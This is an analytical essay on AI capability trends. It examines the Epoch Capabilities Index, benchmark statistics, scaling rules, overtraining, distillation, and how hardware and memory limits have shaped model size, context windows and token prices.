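Google's Gemma models extend the comparison to 2026. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 122 in June 2024 and 131 in March 2025, and its 31-billion-parameter successor scored 142 in April 2026. That is about 11 points a year at nearly constant size.

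Models of the same size and date can still differ in capability. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The one that writes reasoning tokens scored 145 and the other scored 139, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

### How principal components summarise many benchmarks

Researchers who want to know whether capabilities rise together often use principal component analysis. The method looks for a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. It then looks for another combination, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left. In this invented example, four models take three tests:

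| Model | Maths | Coding | Images | Average | Maths minus images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 | +10 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | −10 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 | −10 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | +10 |

The leading component here is the average of the three scores, which accounts for 88% of the variation. The gap between maths and images accounts for the other 12%. A model's average and gap are enough to rebuild all three of its scores. For example, Model D averages 65 and has a gap of 10, so it scores 70 in maths, 65 in coding and 60 on images.

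A researcher might conclude that the models share one general ability. But suppose a company released A, B, C and D a year apart. The average then rises by exactly 10 points a year, so the leading component is also a record of the release dates. Subtracting that trend from each test leaves these differences:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| B | −5 | 0 | +5 |
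| C | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| D | +5 | 0 | −5 |

The correlation between maths and image scores is +0.67 before the subtraction and −1 after it. A correlation of −1 means that a model scoring above the level expected for its date in maths always scores below that level in images. A strong general component can therefore appear even when skills trade off against each other at any given date.

### General ability and the Claude pattern

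*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) brought this approach to wide attention. It used standard benchmark results for about a hundred publicly available models. The leading component accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three together for about 97%. Within a family of similarly trained models, scores on these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

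The sample contains both very weak and fairly strong models, which makes a large general component likely because a tiny model does badly at nearly everything. The result is less informative about whether the leading models of a single season, which are much closer in capability, would rank in the same order on every test.

Burnham (2025), who heads benchmarking at Epoch AI, applied component analysis to newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The leading component again looked like general capability. The second mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because Claude did better at using software tools, and worse at maths and images, than its general capability would suggest. Burnham asked whether the general component appears because skills carry over between tasks or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once. The analysis can't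 distinguish these explanations, because both produce the same scores.

A single capability scale seems even less adequate when models are compared with people. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have struggled with ARC-AGI and scored well above chance on GPQA. A single number for each test-taker therefore cannot rank the two groups correctly on both tests.

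### Growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gives each model one number by design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind it and used the results to forecast progress and look for accelerations. According to Epoch AI, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

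Epoch AI found that the frontier began rising faster around April 2024. Its growth rates were 8.2 points a year before the change and 15.5 after it, as quoted by Tech Jack Solutions. The later rate is easy to find in the table of September 2026, but the earlier one is not:

| Record-setting models | Period | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | March 2023–April 2024 | 126.2 to 127.6 | 1.3 |
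| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 (non-reasoning only) | April 2024–February 2025 | 127.6 to 137.6 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Fable 5 | April 2024–June 2026 | 127.6 to 162.5 | 16 |

The record barely changed for a year after GPT-4, so a rate of 8.2 presumably includes earlier models as well. GPT-4's range is 121 to 130, so any rate measured from GPT-4 is imprecise.

The rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 applies to reasoning models. Epoch AI gives a rate of only 6 points a year for other models, but that rate covers a different period, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which includes the slow year. From April 2024 onwards, the non-reasoning record rose by about 11 points a year, and it was already rising at that pace before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. Reasoning models raised the frontier further, but they can't account for the whole change.

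The single break in April 2024 partly reflects Epoch AI's method, which looks for one date at which the rate changes. Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration could be more gradual.

Growth since then has been steady. A line rising by 14 points a year from o1-mini, the earliest reasoning model in the series, passes within 3 points of every later record up to Fable 5. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Growth at the same rate from GPT-5's score of 150 would give 167 on that date.

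Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November. It now calculates a range of plausible values for all models and benchmarks together, then reports the average and a 90% interval for each model. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are still fixed, so all other scores depend on the gap between those two models. If a revision found that gap to be 10% smaller, a model at 166 would move to about 168 without having improved, so growth rates should come from a single edition of the index. In the new edition, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in mid-November.

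### What a single index leaves out

Suppose two benchmarks, one in maths and one in coding, both have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. One model scores 73% in maths and 27% in coding, and another scores 27% and 73%. The first model's scores correspond to an ECI of 155 in maths and 135 in coding, and the second model's to the reverse. Both models get an overall ECI of 145. The method treats the disagreement between the tests as noise, so the index can rise smoothly even if skills advance at very different speeds.

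A specialised model can score lower than a general model of similar size. On 2 November 2023, DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter programming model, which scored 96 on the index, and the Chinese company 01.AI released a general model of nearly the same size, which scored 117. DeepSeek's model may well have been good at programming, but most of the index measures other things.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well in maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These indices can show that one model is relatively better at maths than another, but not that models as a group are better at maths than at coding, because Epoch AI scales each index to the same level as the general one.

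The maths and software indices also reuse benchmarks from the general index, so some of their agreement with it comes from this overlap. The cybersecurity index is a stronger test because it includes many benchmarks that are not in the general index.

### Skills that advanced at different speeds

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but had been growing at a similar rate.

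METR's measure and the ECI agreed fairly well in 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a study in which the longest software tasks that models could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, or at least 1.6 doublings. Over about the same period, the ECI record rose by 7 points, from o1 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling would give 1.5 doublings. Epoch AI derived the rule from data of this period, so the match is expected and shows only that the rule roughly held when Epoch AI launched the index.

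Cyber capabilities advanced faster than the general trend in 2026. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that models were ahead of its earlier trend on cyber tasks. According to Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31*, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), though its lead in other cyber skills was less clear. The ECI usually rises about 8 points in seven months, and no record-setting model since late 2024 has been that far above the general trend line.

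Open-weight models may also lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general capability. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the closed leaders of six or seven months earlier on cyber tests. On the general index, Kimi K3 scored 157 in July, which closed models had reached about four months earlier. But given the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, that lag could be three to seven months, so the two gaps may be the same.

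In six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But in July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models seemed to struggle to learn from experience, based on a test built around a complex board game. That test measures whether a model improves with repeated attempts rather than how well it plays, so excellent play doesn't imply that a model can learn from experience.

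### Tests based on paid work

Real work has been harder for models than benchmark scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models again in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

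These results show how well models perform, not how fast they are improving. A test can be hard for models even if their scores on it are rising as fast as on other tests. The October round also had only 11 tasks.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). Both rates are low, but the increase is about what one would expect from the rise in the ECI. The record ECI went up by 12 points in that time, which would imply a slope of about 0.17 if the projects behaved like an ordinary benchmark. Epoch AI's published examples include slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML, a programming test, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Two dates can't establish a slope, and the best system in October may not have used the model with the highest ECI. Still, there is no sign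 in these figures that freelance work improved more slowly than other skills.

The order of individual models is less consistent. GPT-5.5 scored a point higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the ECI but completed fewer of the freelance projects (6.3% versus 8.3%). Both differences are small. Fable 5 completed 16.1%, nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8, though its ECI was less than 5 points higher.

Even these tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect scores to rise along with practical usefulness, but point out that the tasks are clearly defined and mostly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is or who has the information.

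### Why benchmarks may agree too much

Benchmark designers prefer tasks with answers that are easy to check, because essays and building plans are slow to grade and graders disagree about them. Developers can also use checkable answers to train models by reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues observed in October 2025 that reasoning models had made their most striking gains in areas with such answers. Scores on checkable tests may therefore rise together because the same training method suits all of them, while skills that are hard to grade improve more slowly and are left out of the comparison.

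A model's rank also depends on which fields a benchmark covers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design and law, and left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering, so it would have ranked lower on a software benchmark, and its lead would have looked more complete if software had been left out. The 206 tasks average about 19 per field. If they are pass or fail, a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 10 percentage points too high or too low in any one field by chance.

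Saturation makes models look more alike than they are. Benchmarks usually reach this point within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The ECI formula shows what happens to two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 145 | At 150 | At 160 | At 165 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 48% | 72% | 96% | 98% |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 49% | 59% | 76% | 83% |

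Going from 145 to 150 adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, while going from 160 to 165 adds fewer than 3. Small gains on ARC-AGI alone therefore don't show that progress has stopped, and comparing two tests can wrongly suggest that one skill has overtaken the other. In 2025 the best GPQA Diamond score rose from about 75% to 85%, while the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25%. The larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't show that models improved more on that test, because the two scores started at such different points on the curve.

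Researchers replace saturated tests with harder ones, which creates a further selection effect. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A test on which every model scores zero for years is unlikely to become widely used, so skills with no visible progress tend to be missing from the average.

Companies also have a reason to train for widely used tests. If a company trains its next model for fifteen well-known benchmarks and raises each score by 10 points, the analysis will produce a strong general component even if practice on one test did not improve scores on the others. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are.

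Private tasks are a useful check because companies can't train for tests they haven't seen. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks from Epoch AI's own office work, and both were also at or near the top of the ECI that month. The evidence is modest because there were so few tasks and models, but it suggests that at least part of the general component is an ability that carries over to unfamiliar work.

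## Explanations for the divergence

Four changes could explain why capability kept rising while model sizes, context windows and token prices stalled or reversed. Researchers corrected the rule they used to balance model size against training data. Far more people began using the models, which made small ones more attractive. Companies also moved computing power into practice, synthetic text and longer answers, and a limited supply of memory and chips restricted what they could afford to serve. These changes should affect the three figures differently:

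| Change | Model size | Longest window | Token price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rule for size and data | Slower growth | Little effect | Lower than under the old rule |
| Heavier use | Smaller at a given performance | Shorter, since every user needs a cache | Lower |
| Compute moved to practice and reasoning | Smaller, until these gains get expensive | Longer | Lower per token, though perhaps not per task |
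| Scarce memory and chips | Smaller, until hardware improves | Limited | Higher when demand outgrows supply |

### A corrected rule for size and data

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, which should grow as the 0.73 power of compute. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.4 times as large but would train on only about 1.9 times as much text.

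*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a model makes during training. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team had not matched that schedule to the length of each run. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed their company's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

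The new rule, D = 20N, turns the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, into C = 120N², so

N = √(C ÷ 120)

The optimal model for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, has about 400 billion parameters. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, it has about 2 trillion. The optimal model is thus only five times as large with 25 times the compute, whereas Kaplan's exponent would make it more than ten times as large. The correction also implies that GPT-3 was too big for its compute. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, but the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

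This explains why the rapid growth of the GPT-3 years ended, but not why sizes fell afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of compute, so sizes should still have grown about 2.2-fold a year. The largest known total parameter count grew only 14% a year between GPT-4 and Kimi K3.

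Part of the gap arises because the models with the most training compute were often not the most capable. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by about 56. Under the rule, tripling the compute calls for a model only 1.7 times as large, so the size of the leading models should have nearly levelled off. The rule doesn't predict a fall to an eighth of GPT-4's size, which is Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o.

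The rule also comes from experiments on dense models. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters in total. If it was a mixture-of-experts model, its active parameter count is the one to compare with 400 billion, but OpenAI has never published it. Erdil lists the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's as one cause of the shrinkage but notes that it could happen only once.

### Heavy use and overtraining

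The Chinchilla rule minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. It leaves out the compute needed to serve the model afterwards. If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total is

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

Both terms contain N, but a developer can offset a smaller N with more training text only in the first term. The table below assumes three models that reach the same loss. Its token counts are also assumptions, but in any realistic case a model smaller than the Chinchilla size needs more training compute to reach that loss. The last four columns are in units of 10²⁵ operations.

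| Parameters | Training tokens | Training alone | After serving 1 trillion tokens | After 100 trillion | After 1,000 trillion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 billion | 8 trillion | 1.9 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 82 |
| 200 billion | 22 trillion | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 43 |
| 100 billion | 200 trillion | 12 | 12 | 14 | 32 |

The 400-billion-parameter model is the cheapest if hardly anyone uses it. The 200-billion-parameter model makes up for its extra training after processing about 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's claim that it was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. At that rate, 18 trillion tokens would take about four hours, though any one model would take longer because Google spreads the traffic over several.

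Training a small model well past the Chinchilla ratio is called overtraining. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2023) added expected use to the Chinchilla calculation and concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. Developers of open models have done this. Epoch AI's compute figures for three of Meta's Llama 3 models imply about 15 trillion training tokens each. A commenter on the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* gives figures for Kimi K2 of about 15 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

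| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens per active parameter | Size under the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 39 | 560 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 210 | 230 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 470 | 160 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 1,900 | 77 billion |

Kimi K2 is probably less overtrained than its ratio implies. The same commenter suggests that a model that activates such a small share of its parameters might need about 240 tokens per active parameter to be compute-optimal, in which case Moonshot trained it on only twice the optimal amount of text.

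Erdil gives Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B as an example of training compute increasing while model size stayed the same. He thinks demand after ChatGPT far exceeded what companies had planned for, which would explain why the reversal came in 2023. It would also explain why prices fell, since smaller models cost less to run.

Later developments are harder to explain if heavy use is the main cause. The number of tokens processed worldwide was still growing about tenfold a year in 2026, according to estimates Epoch AI cites, yet some leading models got bigger. More use lowers the best size for a given level of performance, but companies were also aiming for higher performance, which raises the best size. They could also sell several sizes at once and keep the most expensive one for difficult work.

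Token counts also overstate the extra computation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reported that AI agents used 5.2 times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter in August 2026, and that more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. A cached token takes up memory but requires little new arithmetic.

### Distillation

A company can also train a large model once, use it to teach a smaller one, and serve only the small one. In the simplest version, the large model generates text for the small model to train on. In another, the small model learns from the probabilities that the large model assigns to each possible next token. For example, ordinary text completes "The capital of Australia is" with one answer, Canberra. A large model might assign 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and almost nothing to Tuesday, so the small model also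 learns which wrong answers are plausible.

If distillation is common, released models could shrink while the largest models inside companies keep growing, and published sizes would understate how much capability depends on size. Token prices would fall too, since customers pay to run the small model.

Distillation from larger models plausibly explains some of the shrinkage in model size, but outsiders can't tell how much. Erdil thought it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic had distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He was probably wrong about Sonnet, since Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". OpenAI hasn't confirmed whether GPT-4o was distilled.

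### Compute moved to practice, synthetic text and reasoning

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training it learns to predict text, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Developers of reasoning models shifted the balance towards post-training because they found ways to get useful gains from much more of it, mainly through reinforcement learning.

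Small models have an advantage here because the model has to generate tokens for each practice attempt at a task, and a smaller model uses less computation per token. With 10²⁴ operations for generation, a model with a trillion active parameters can produce 500 billion tokens, or 50 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. A model with 100 billion active parameters can make 500 million attempts, though it may succeed less often. Researchers also get experimental results sooner with the smaller model.

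The same trade-off applies when customers use the model. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes ten reasoning tokens for every answer token does as much arithmetic per answer token as a model with 1.1 trillion active parameters that answers directly. A company that expects its model to reason at length therefore has an incentive to make it small and fast.

Developers can also use more compute without adding parameters by generating synthetic training text. If a 400-billion-parameter model writes 40 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best quarter, generating the text takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on the remaining 10 trillion tokens takes another 6 × 10²⁴. The usual 6ND figure covers only the training, which is less than a sixth of the total. Epoch AI also asks whether the compute used to train the larger model should count.

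All three uses of compute should lead to smaller models and cheaper tokens. They should also increase demand for longer windows, because reasoning and tool use fill the context. Epoch AI calculates that an agent recording its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens per image, would fill a million tokens in about half an hour. Ten million tokens would last almost six hours. Yet the leading companies' longest windows stopped growing in 2024, so something else must have limited their length.

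### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI tried a much larger pre-training run before it changed course. It released the resulting model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that these prices are 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's at launch, and thinks they probably reflect the model's size. He also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said that no single cluster of chips had enough compute, so the company had to train across several.

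Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ about ninefold. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, three times its figure for GPT-4. It marks the number as low-precision and seems to have inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute was known. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶. A commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* puts it at 100 to 200 times Kimi K2's, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶.

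Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier main version of GPT had used more than the one before. GPT-5 still scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its input tokens cost one-sixtieth as much.

Epoch AI illustrates how this could happen with rough costs. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The newer methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total cost by a factor of about nine. The tenfold saving on pre-training is an estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

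OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and might have got a better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a model that large would have needed more experiments, more computing power to run them and more good practice tasks, at a time when Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a larger model instead.

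GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 only in the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. Spending on compute kept growing even though final runs had become cheaper. By late 2026 it was rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

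Developers also could not keep saving this way. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and any large increase after that would require a much larger overall budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since sold GPT-6 Astra at eight times GPT-5's input price, which would fit a costlier model but doesn't establish its training compute.

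### Memory and linked chips

Serving a large model well takes a lot of fast memory, and the chips that hold the model need fast links between them. Until recently, a common unit was a machine with eight linked chips. With Nvidia H200s, such a machine has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which is too little for Kimi K3's weights, at about 1.4 terabytes in compressed form. Nvidia's newer GB300 NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack with 20.7 terabytes, and K3's weights take up about 7% of that.

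Linking more chips together frees memory for users' key-value caches, even if the chips stay the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 0.8 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. Nine separate eight-chip H200 machines need nine copies of it, which leaves about 3 terabytes in total for the caches. If all 72 chips could share one copy, they would have 9.4 terabytes left and could serve roughly three times as many long conversations.

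A rack that can read 576 terabytes a second is also faster. In theory, it could read all of K3's weights 411 times a second, while eight H200s would manage 27 times even if the model fitted in their memory. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with measured runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that real systems achieved about 30% of the stated bandwidth. At that rate, each user would get about 123 tokens a second from the rack and 8 from the H200s, unless the software generates several tokens per step. Epoch AI regards 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users accept.

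NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, reports that a GB300 rack processes up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 machine when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many when running the larger Kimi K3. Part of the difference is probably due to K3's poor fit on eight H200s. "Up to" figures come from the most favourable settings. SemiAnalysis measured gains of up to 100-fold over the older H100 when the GB300 rack used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit, and up to 65-fold when both used 8-bit.

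In November 2026, Epoch AI's Jason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. (He is not the Li who designed the test of obscure facts.) The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones. In *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the Russian technology site iXBT sets out the results for all AI chips sold:

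| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Growth in capacity to serve agents, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2–5.1) |
| Growth in peak 8-bit arithmetic over the same year | 2.6-fold |
| Share of agent capacity from Nvidia's Blackwell chips | 73% |
| Share of peak arithmetic from Blackwell chips | 50% |
| Gain per chip from H200 to GB300 | 8-fold |
| Expected gain per chip from GB300 to the next generation | 2.2-fold |

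Capacity to serve agents therefore grew about 1.8 times as much as arithmetic capacity, mainly because Blackwell chips suit this work. The index describes the hardware's potential performance. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the GB300 delivered about half the modelled throughput in a test with Kimi K3. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the capacity of the whole stock grew 4.6-fold.

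Long contexts use up this capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran a model like Kimi K2.6. It assumed that each request produces 1,000 output tokens and that the model processes the whole input from scratch.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
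| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Increasing the input 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts output 40-fold, mostly because the chips have more input to process for each answer. Even counting input and output together, they process only about a third as many tokens per second at the longer length. Caching avoids much of the repeated processing, but long agent sessions then fill the chips' memory, according to SemiAnalysis.

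The halt in context window growth is better explained by the memory a company needs to hold thousands of users' contexts at once than by the memory needed for a single request, which newer designs have greatly reduced. According to Epoch AI, Google decided not to release a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run. Low accuracy near a million tokens may also have made longer windows less attractive.

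Scarcity is also consistent with the price rises of early 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand grew about tenfold, and it expected tokens from large models to become more expensive. OpenAI doubled its flagship price in April and had doubled it again by September. Scarcity explains the 20% cuts in November less well, unless new chips or better software eased the shortage. Any such relief may not last, because the memory maker Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

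### Whether size has lost importance

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-5's smaller training run seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a big disaster. Grok 4.5 supports the same view, since it has half of Grok 4's stated parameters and xAI presented it as a rival to Claude Opus.

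Several companies have paid for larger models, though, which they would have little reason to do if size no longer mattered. Moonshot nearly tripled its total parameter count with Kimi K3, xAI has trained a 2.5-trillion-parameter Grok, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is probably much larger than GPT-4o. But companies can misjudge the benefit. Musk said that the 2.5-trillion-parameter model was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

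K3 is the best case to examine because Moonshot publishes both the sizes and the prices of its models. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on the capability index in spring 2026, and K3 scored 157 about three months later. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months, which leaves only 1.5 points for the extra parameters. That is well within the uncertainty of the scores, which also come from different editions of the index. The price followed the model's computing needs much more closely than the score did. The output price rose 3.75-fold, from $4 to $15 per million tokens, while active parameters rose 3.25-fold.

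Others argue that making models larger still improves them, but that other methods were cheaper for a while. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters over eight months of 2024. tmychow used them to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 was at least as large as the trend predicts. On this view, GPT-4.5 wasn't a failure, but OpenAI got better returns from other methods.

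The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Llama models came out close together, so methods changed little between them, while GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 came out almost two years apart. Better methods should have raised GPT-4.5's score even without extra compute. Since its score only matched the trend, the extra compute may have achieved less than usual.

Common benchmarks may also fail to measure some benefits of size. Erdil expects small models to lose coherence in long contexts and to lack the complex pattern recognition that harder problems need. He predicts that larger models will pull ahead of smaller ones as both get more compute for answering. Li's test supports part of this. Scores on obscure facts rose with model size but hardly at all with release date, while scores on science questions improved quickly over time at a fixed size.

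Results from the expensive models of 2026 hint at the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on freelance projects but only a few points ahead on the capability index. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5, which could mean that the model is larger, that Anthropic trained it more on long tasks, or that Anthropic set the price at what customers would pay. Because the size of Fable 5 isn't known, the result can't show how much parameter count contributes.

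Erdil and Epoch AI also argue that serving costs limited model size and that models should grow again as hardware improves. This explanation fits the timing best, since models shrank when demand surged in 2023 and 2024, and some grew again as 72-chip racks spread in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and even if half of its price is profit, it still costs almost four times as much to serve.

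However, that guess depends on the assumed profit margin. If OpenAI's margin on GPT-5.5 is closer to 87%, the two models cost the same to serve. The rise in flagship prices is also ambiguous, because a company might charge more for a larger model, or for an unchanged one when chips are scarce. Serving costs are the best-supported explanation for the changes in direction, but overtraining and better post-training are needed to explain why smaller models became so capable.

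Model size looks more likely to recover gradually than to grow fast again. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the compute used in training runs grew fivefold a year, those runs would take up a rising share of the chips while customers also want more of them. Even if developers found the compute, models following the Chinchilla rule would become only 2.2 times as large each year.

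### Comparing products rather than experiments

Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI changed the amount of pre-training, the post-training methods, the practice tasks, the use of reasoning tokens and probably the model's size. The 12-point gain is the combined effect of these changes. It can't show that a smaller model is better, or that GPT-5 would have gained nothing from more parameters, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen a GPT-4.5-sized model with GPT-5's post-training.

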